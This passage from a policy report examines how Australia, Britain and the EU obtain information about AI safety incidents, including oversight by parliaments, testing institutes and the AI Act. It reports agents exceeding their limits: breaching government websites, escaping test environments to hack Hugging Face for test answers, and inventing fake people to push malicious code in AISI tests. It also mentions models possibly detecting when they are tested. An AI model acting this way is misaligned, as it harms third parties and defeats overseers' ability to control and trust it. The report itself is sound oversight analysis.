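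Kwon's most important admission, reported by Information Age, was that Services Australia "might not have" discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. When Albanese announced the breach, the government knew of possible contact with three sites besides the Medicare portal, and Marles had said those three cases appeared entirely normal.

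The committee had no power to check some of the companies' answers. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Both may well be right. The companies also used their written submissions to ask for changes to Australian copyright law, which they said would encourage them to train models in the country. An opinion piece published by a think tank, The Point's *AI Select Committee*, asked in its headline whether the exercise was scrutiny or a corporate sales pitch.

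On 12 October the committee sent early advice to the prime minister. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, early access for security agencies to new models trained in Australia, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI. The next day The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported one senator's concern about interference and an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. If the accusation is true, ministers had influence over advice that was partly about their own failings. The committee had members from both main parties, and the letter asked for demanding new rules, so any vetting cannot have made it harmless to the government or the industry.

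Ministers talked in September about whether OpenAI might have broken the law. The Australian Federal Police later told the inquiry, in reply to a written question, that no criminal investigation or prosecution over the breach had begun, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The fullest account of the government's conduct came from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Gallagher tabled on 23 November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. Parliament learned from them about the unread email, the plan for an agreement on publicity and the late call to the AI Safety Institute. Members did not have this information when they questioned OpenAI, and it probably came too late for the committee's final report as well. The report was due on 30 November, but Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* described it as already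 delivered on 24 November.

The committee's report made 46 recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee called for a standing parliamentary committee on AI, more money for the AI Safety Institute, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Under its recommendations, evaluators would also work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which would help outsiders verify the companies' answers. But the leading developers train most of their models outside Australia, and the committee suggested that they could meet this requirement through the international network of safety institutes. The Network would then have to do much more than it does now, because its members would need to accept one another's inspections and pass on findings about companies in their own countries.

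### The rapid review and the planned regulator

The government ran its own inquiry in parallel. *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 24 September, set up a rapid review of whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. The review was also meant to inform Australia's part in developing common international standards for reporting safety incidents. The department led it with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, so agencies that had handled the email were helping to assess how well the government had handled it.

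On 10 November the cabinet accepted all 18 recommendations. The department published them that day, but HeadTopics reported that the full review was not yet public and that journalists had no chance to study the details before questioning Albanese. Outsiders could therefore see the recommended changes more easily than the evidence behind them.

Albanese described the reporting duty in firmer terms than the reviewers had used. In CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, he listed "mandatory AI company reporting" among the recommendations. EconoTimes pointed out that Recommendation 3 is for the government to *consider* mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents involving agents, and that it sets no start date. The government does seem committed to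 going further, since it promised a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, and it plans legislation in 2027. The reporting deadline was still undecided.

The government is considering six obligations for developers, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. Companies would have to keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, notify the government promptly of incidents, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the rules. Only the published frameworks would necessarily reach the public. Incident reports and evaluation results would go first to the regulator or the ministry, so how much Parliament saw would depend on what the new law says about passing them on.

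Another open question is whether regulators may punish a company for what it reports. The government expects to give some protection to developers that report in time. The parliamentary committee recommended that regulators should not be able to penalise companies using information they must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This is one answer to Wei and Heim's worry that people hide mistakes from whoever can fine them. But in the Medicare breach, the authorities' only lead was the company's email. If an investigation prompted by a report does not count as independent, a company in a similar case could protect itself from penalties by reporting first.

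The reviewers also recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Such an offence would come too late to cover the June breach, for which HeadTopics did not expect OpenAI to face any consequences.

Gallagher asked for the Medicare statistics to be moved to a better-protected government site, and at the end of September the government ordered all departments to list their older computer systems and report on the risks, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*.

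The government had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national AI standards, before any Australian official knew about the breach, so the breach did not cause everything it announced. The clearest change is the decision to have a dedicated regulator backed by penalties, because a minister had defended not having one in May. As of early December 2026, neither the regulator nor the reporting duty exists in law.

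### Whether Parliament did well without an international scheme

On a favourable reading, Parliament did not need help from abroad to find out what had happened. Within three weeks of the announcement, a committee had questioned a senior executive in public and sent advice to the prime minister, and the government later said its plans matched that advice. A senator's request led to the release of embarrassing internal messages, and the answer to a written question showed that the police had no case. Australia had little power over OpenAI, but legislators could get information from ministers.

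The less favourable reading is that none of this could have started if OpenAI had stayed silent. The dates show how much of the delay came before anyone in Parliament could do anything about it:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI, in logs it had not yet searched |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI's security team |
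| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Services Australia, ASD and, from 17 September, Gallagher's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the prime minister's office, other ministers and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September to 23 November | 60 | The public knew of the breach; the government held the internal messages |

Of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement, 83 passed before OpenAI reported the breach. A reporting scheme would have shortened only part of that delay. If the EU code's longest deadline, 15 days, had applied in Australia from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened them.

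This incident also might not have qualified for a mandatory reporting scheme, because Services Australia rated it low impact and most reporting rules apply only to serious harm. The Australian proposal may cover such cases better, since misaligned behaviour could trigger a report even when it causes little damage.

The second reading is more convincing about how Parliament learned of the breach, and the first is more convincing about what Parliament did afterwards. OpenAI was under some pressure to write, since it had been embarrassed in July and was contacting affected organisations around the world. But another company might have searched less thoroughly or kept the results to itself, and Parliament would have had no way of knowing. The case therefore supports a duty to report more strongly than it supports leaving matters to legislators.

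An international channel between governments would not necessarily have served Parliament better. A foreign agency would probably have written to ASD or a ministry in confidence, and those offices might have treated the matter as they treated OpenAI's email, as a minor technical problem with some risk of bad publicity. In September they also had to consider that the company might publish the story itself. Without that possibility, ministers might have learned of the breach earlier but had less reason to announce it.

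## Britain's AI Security Institute and the models withheld from it

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from a company's email because it had no other source. Britain has had better access to information than almost any other host state. AISI, founded by the government in 2023, has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Its budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that the US government allocates to its own centre, CAISI, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But in September 2026 an American company released a leading model without letting AISI test it first.

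### Testing by agreement

Because testing is voluntary, developers also decide how early AISI sees a model. Public versions of a model usually have filters that block dangerous requests, such as help with hacking. Developers let AISI switch these off so that it can measure what the model can do without them. AISI can then warn the developer and ministers, and it publishes some of its results. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and the technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from the work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

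Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that some developers had not given the institute their models for testing before release, although they had agreed to at a summit the previous November. In January 2025 the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. But the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes the aim as strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the statute might not have let it require developers to hand over their models. In September 2026 there was still no government AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

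### What the Network tests and publishes

Public institutes also test models together through the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their joint exercises have focused mostly on how to test models, and much less on which models are dangerous.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names the model and gives its scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After a correction,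 Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the American score was more than nine points above the British one, after the American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model.

If two institutes can score the same model several points apart, a developer can quote whichever result it prefers, and a regulator that relies on a foreign institute's score needs to know how the testers got it.

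The Network ran a second exercise in February 2025 and a third, on AI agents, in July 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants in the third exercise from nine of the ten members, all except the United States, where most frontier developers are based. One group of institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents passed about 40% of the time in English. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. An earlier exercise on ordinary conversation had produced pass rates as high as 99%. The institutes also used AI models to grade the agents. These graders disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time and were usually more lenient.

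The published account calls the two agents Model A and Model B. A separate AISI-led cybersecurity exercise used Model E and Model F. The participants were mainly studying methods, and ranking products on so little data would have been unfair. Commercial secrecy can't fully explain the anonymity, because both models in the cybersecurity exercise were open-source. A Kenyan consumer group or a Canadian MP who read these results would learn that agents are often unsafe, but not which company to ask about it.

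In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, intended for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities, and running and recording the tests. The list covers how to test a model well but not whom to tell if the model does badly.

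The Canadian institute came closer to that question in a companion paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for details that could help an attacker or spoil later tests, such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons or ways of defeating a model's safeguards. A model's name doesn't obviously fall under either exception, so under the Canadian approach the Network would probably have had to say which models it tested in 2025. A French paper from the same meeting advised institutes with limited resources to settle first what decision a test will inform, and for whom. An institute following this advice could plan some of its tests around what a parliament or regulator needs to decide.

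### AISI's own incident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the task 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters off and the agents connected to the open internet. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

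In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

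Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have gone beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for Sol. These rates are rough because one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could succeed only by going outside the task, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were adequate.

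This disclosure is much more useful to an overseer than the Network's results, because it names the models, counts their actions and describes the tester's mistakes. AISI's agreements evidently did not stop it from publishing an embarrassing finding about two developers. It may have had little choice, since the agents had left traces on GitHub, a public platform for software projects, and AISI had to tell GitHub and the other people affected. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The two were still settling the scope when AISI published, so AISI had a say in what its reviewers would examine.

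By October, AISI and Anthropic had both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested. Only the first explanation would reassure a regulator. If Anthropic alone had run the tests, outsiders would have had little basis for questioning its explanation.

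### The models that did not arrive

British ministers had presented early access as a national strength. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that four days earlier the US commerce secretary had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the latest versions of both models. The restriction was temporary.

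In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called Britain's pre-release access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He would consider a law to force testing if one became necessary. This comes close to the pessimists' prediction that ministers would treat access to foreign information as a reason not to legislate. Some officials were less confident. The Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

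On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. It left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad, but did not explain why it had excluded AISI.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House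 reportedly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models.

In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both accounts can be true if American reviewers saw Astra first. It is less clear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, made more than three weeks before the story appeared.

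The models at issue in late September included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI could presumably still examine a model after release, but too late for the developer to fix problems before customers encountered them. MPs would also have struggled to find out what the American review involved. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework and that groups from both left and right were asking it to.

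On 12 October, the day before AISI was due to appear before MPs, Narayan announced that it was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the White House request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the inclusion of a Google model did not show whether those two companies had resumed sharing. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Narayan conceded in The Indian Express that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

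### What MPs could find out

The Commons committee that covers business and technology had trouble arranging even a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request from July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. MPs questioned the institute in public on 13 October.

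De Zoete was more forthcoming about access. He wrote to Byrne in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter gave MPs an official answer about a press story that the government had preferred to play down. The passages that ITPro and Mint quoted cover which models AISI had tested, but not what it found.

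It is unclear how far AISI's agreements with developers restrict what it can tell a committee. De Zoete's letter and the August disclosure suggest that AISI can at least name models and describe serious misbehaviour. It may not be able to share full test results, since these could contain a company's trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker.

MPs have the same rights under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 as anyone else, and the Act gives them little help with such material. It exempts information that a company supplied in confidence, and information whose release would damage commercial interests, national security or relations with another country. Officials must weigh the public interest before using some of these exemptions, but results from an unreleased American model could fall under several at once.

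A select committee can summon witnesses, call for documents and hear sensitive evidence in private without relying on that Act. But only a vote of the whole House of Commons can order a secretary of state to hand over papers, and a government with a majority can usually win that vote. The committee therefore depends largely on the cooperation of ministers, who in turn depend on developers to cooperate with them.

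Two other committees worked mainly from public information. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asks what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. It does not ask about the incident in AISI's own tests. Later that month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that Britain's regulators could not test AI systems before release or block them, and called for a single AI regulator.

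At the hearing on 13 October, Byrne's committee partly made up for its lack of inside knowledge of the AI companies by calling former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first. They explained why they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

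Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at OpenAI, told the hearing that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that he offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It may well be, but OpenAI had set the standard, judged the model against it and chosen when to tell MPs.

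### Ten gaps in the law

The committee published its conclusions on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Half of them concern what the authorities can find out:

- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no compulsory safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed
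- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Britain has no legal definition of unacceptable harm and no power to halt unsafe development. Its controls on training and on companies' internal use of models are too weak, as are its safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release. People harmed by AI lack adequate routes to compensation.

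Even perfect access for AISI would not affect this second group. In the terms of the earlier example, a test result can change *q*, the estimated chance that a danger is real, but it does not directly raise *a*, the chance of making the developer comply. To raise that chance, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. AISI would provide technical evidence, and ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk to accept.

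There is a good case for keeping AISI separate from the regulator. Developers might share less with AISI if it could also punish them, as Wei and Heim's work on incident reporting suggests. But the regulator would need AISI's findings to do its job, and developers would know that. A right to demand access to models would help, though it might be hard to enforce against an American company whose government had told it to wait.

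The committee seems to have learned a good deal from events that became public abroad. Its summary mentions agents that broke out of test environments and others that entered government systems. The second description fits the Medicare breach. Australia's prime minister had announced that breach, so British MPs knew about it and did not need a confidential exchange to use it. The committee also told ministers that seeking international agreement must not delay protection at home, according to the Society for Computers and Law.

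### Whether companies act on what testers find

On the day the MPs reported, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of what happens after outsiders test a model. It covers 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then narrowed down the findings in two steps.

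The researchers first picked out 211 adverse findings from tests of identifiable models or developers that might count as safety hazards under frontier developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response.

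Governments also rarely responded. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings (about 19%), and only one case involved binding action.

The study can count only what is public, so a company that quietly fixed a fault after an AISI test would be counted as not responding. This could happen often, since one purpose of testing models before release is to let developers fix problems first. A company might also make a change without saying which report prompted it. The 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing.

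Like the researchers, however, MPs, journalists and campaigners mostly can't see private repairs, so they can't check whether AISI's warnings work. The need for an identifiable model is also a drawback of the Network's anonymity, because nobody outside the Network could check whether Model A's developer had done anything about its failures.

The researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. Such procedures would probably help Parliament more than another round of joint tests. If a developer had to reply publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time, MPs could question it about the reply without seeing the sensitive parts of the test.

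### The government's answer

The government had not formally answered the committee's report by early December. It normally has two months to do so. Narayan had avoided a commitment before the hearing, writing to Byrne on 23 September only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims, including prompt incident reporting by developers and independent checks on how they manage risk. Both address gaps the MPs had identified. But Burnham hoped to achieve them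 through international agreement, and in the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

The G20 includes the United States, whose president dismissed the idea of international guardrails in September. If Britain waits for the compact before it legislates, the United States, which can withhold models from AISI, will also be able to delay the law that MPs want.

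Burnham also read MPs parts of a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend. In it, AISI warned, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, so Parliament and the public learned of its advice within days. The passages he read out named no company or model, so MPs had no particular developer to question about the warning.

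## The European Union: shared reporting backed by legal powers

The European Union can legally require AI developers to provide much of the information that Britain can only request. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The 27 member states have left enforcement of the Act's rules on these models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so OpenAI and Anthropic must report incidents to a foreign authority that can fine them.

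EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The changes postponed the duties on many high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit) to 2027 and 2028 and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

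### What developers have to report

The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter expected the chapter to cover about five to 15 companies. In a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years.

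The Code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it is meeting its legal duties. It sets these deadlines for a first incident report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the company becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model | 5 |
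| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

A company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company can add a root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses later.

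The five-day deadline matters most for agents that break into other people's systems. It comes only from the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a break-in that did no serious damage.

Every deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. The Code tells signatories to look for incidents in press and police reports, social media and incident databases, but sets no limit on how long they may take to find one. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

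The Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the office that reads the report can also fine the company, a combination Wei and Heim advised against.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office demand information beyond a developer's first account. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, Mondaq explains. Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The Commission can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

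The AI Office can also interview people and inspect premises, but Mondaq mentions these powers only in connection with AI systems, meaning products built on a model. They may not apply to an enquiry about the model alone.

Sources disagree about the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this is probably first-hand knowledge. For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Providers of general-purpose models seem to have less choice, since Mondaq says they can be fined for ignoring one.

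### Where a report can stop

Suppose an American developer learns on 1 March that its agent has broken into a Portuguese hospital's computers, and the developer treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Code, its first report must reach the AI Office by 6 March. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 3 April.

The Portuguese authorities may not get the report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must inform the AI Office "and, as appropriate," national authorities. The article does not define when this is appropriate, and it does not require the AI Office to forward a copy.

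Neither Article 55 nor the Code's commitment on incidents mentions parliaments. Portuguese legislators could question their minister, who might know nothing about the matter. They would then be in a weaker position than the Australian senator who asked for the Medicare papers, because Australia's government had the papers.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can question the Commission, and AI Office officials appear before their committees. But MEPs need to know what to ask about, and the answers may be limited. Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers information that companies supply under Article 55. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests that authorities should protect, including trade secrets, public security, legal proceedings and the effective enforcement of the Act. These interests give the Commission many grounds for saying little, but it could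 probably still publish a short account with the sensitive details removed.

Some researchers may learn more through the AI Office's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. But the European Commission says each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality, so they can more easily use what they learn to advise the Office than to inform the public.

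The Code gives the public no right to see incident reports. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The hospital could disclose the break-in itself, but only if someone had told it about the incident.

A report can therefore lawfully go no further than the AI Office. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted the Office to work much more closely with other jurisdictions, using its unusual knowledge of developers while respecting trade secrets and security. That could help countries such as Australia, but the information would go mostly to their governments, under the same restrictions.

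### The enquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers arose from safety evaluations at two companies. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left those tests connected to the internet.

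Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. Outsiders cannot check whether they met the Code's five-day deadline, because neither the Commission nor the companies have published when the companies learned of the incidents or reported them. At the end of July an official said only that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", Reuters reported.

The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and followed up with formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

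On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. In October, the Commission had asked them for more details of the breaches and asked whether any had affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

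The Commission has rejected a developer's voluntary account and legally required a better one, which neither the Australian nor the British authorities could do. As of early December, it had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a fine. Four months is not long for an investigation of this kind, but delay matters more in AI than in most industries because developers may replace the models concerned before the Commission decides.

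The public knows about the enquiries from Virkkunen's speeches and from leaks. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. Journalists can report that the Commission was dissatisfied with the companies' documents, but they can't read the documents or judge whether the Commission was right.

### Whether the Act covers tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to these incidents. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act's wording considerably supports this argument. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(8) still excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into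 service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could say it had no duty under the Act to assess the risk or report the attack.

A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible but hard to find in the text. The testing exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, meaning supplied it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A developer whose agent breaks into someone's servers has not supplied anything, even though the break-in affects the market.

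The Commission has other arguments available:

- *Real-world testing.* Article 2(8) does not exclude tests "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a working company is certainly operating in the real world. Against this, the Act describes a plan for such tests that sets out their aims, location and duration. Its drafters seem to have had deliberate trials in mind, and these escapes were accidents.
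- *Failure to assess risk.* Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 helps here, because it requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.
- *The Code.* Signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and the chapter expressly includes development before release. The Code cannot extend the Act, so breaking this promise would not in itself be illegal. But a company that relies on the Code as proof of compliance would find it awkward to ignore that part.

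The exclusion ends when a company releases a model, so it should not cover later tests of that model. For models that were never released, the companies seem to have the better argument on the wording, but the EU's courts may eventually have to decide.

Legislators could settle the question by changing the Act. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether the Act needed updating to cover technology still in testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had recently amended the Act, but it is dated 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, so it could not take the attack into account.

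The dispute affects information-sharing as well as fines. Many of the known cases of agents breaking into outside systems in 2026 happened during training or testing. If the exclusion applies to them, the EU's mandatory reporting scheme will not cover many of the incidents other countries most want to hear about, and the Commission will again depend on companies to volunteer the information.

### Brussels and the national authorities

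The July amendments further concentrated supervision of the leading developers in Brussels. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That should include ChatGPT. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems.

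This arguably displaced very little, because many national authorities were not ready. According to the amending regulation, member states were late in setting up their national arrangements. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a European Commission press release about the August start date, reminded member states that enforcement would depend on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities.

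National authorities will receive their own incident reports, because providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that these providers must investigate without delay and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could spoil a later inquiry. But the authorities will have fewer systems to supervise until the postponed duties take effect.

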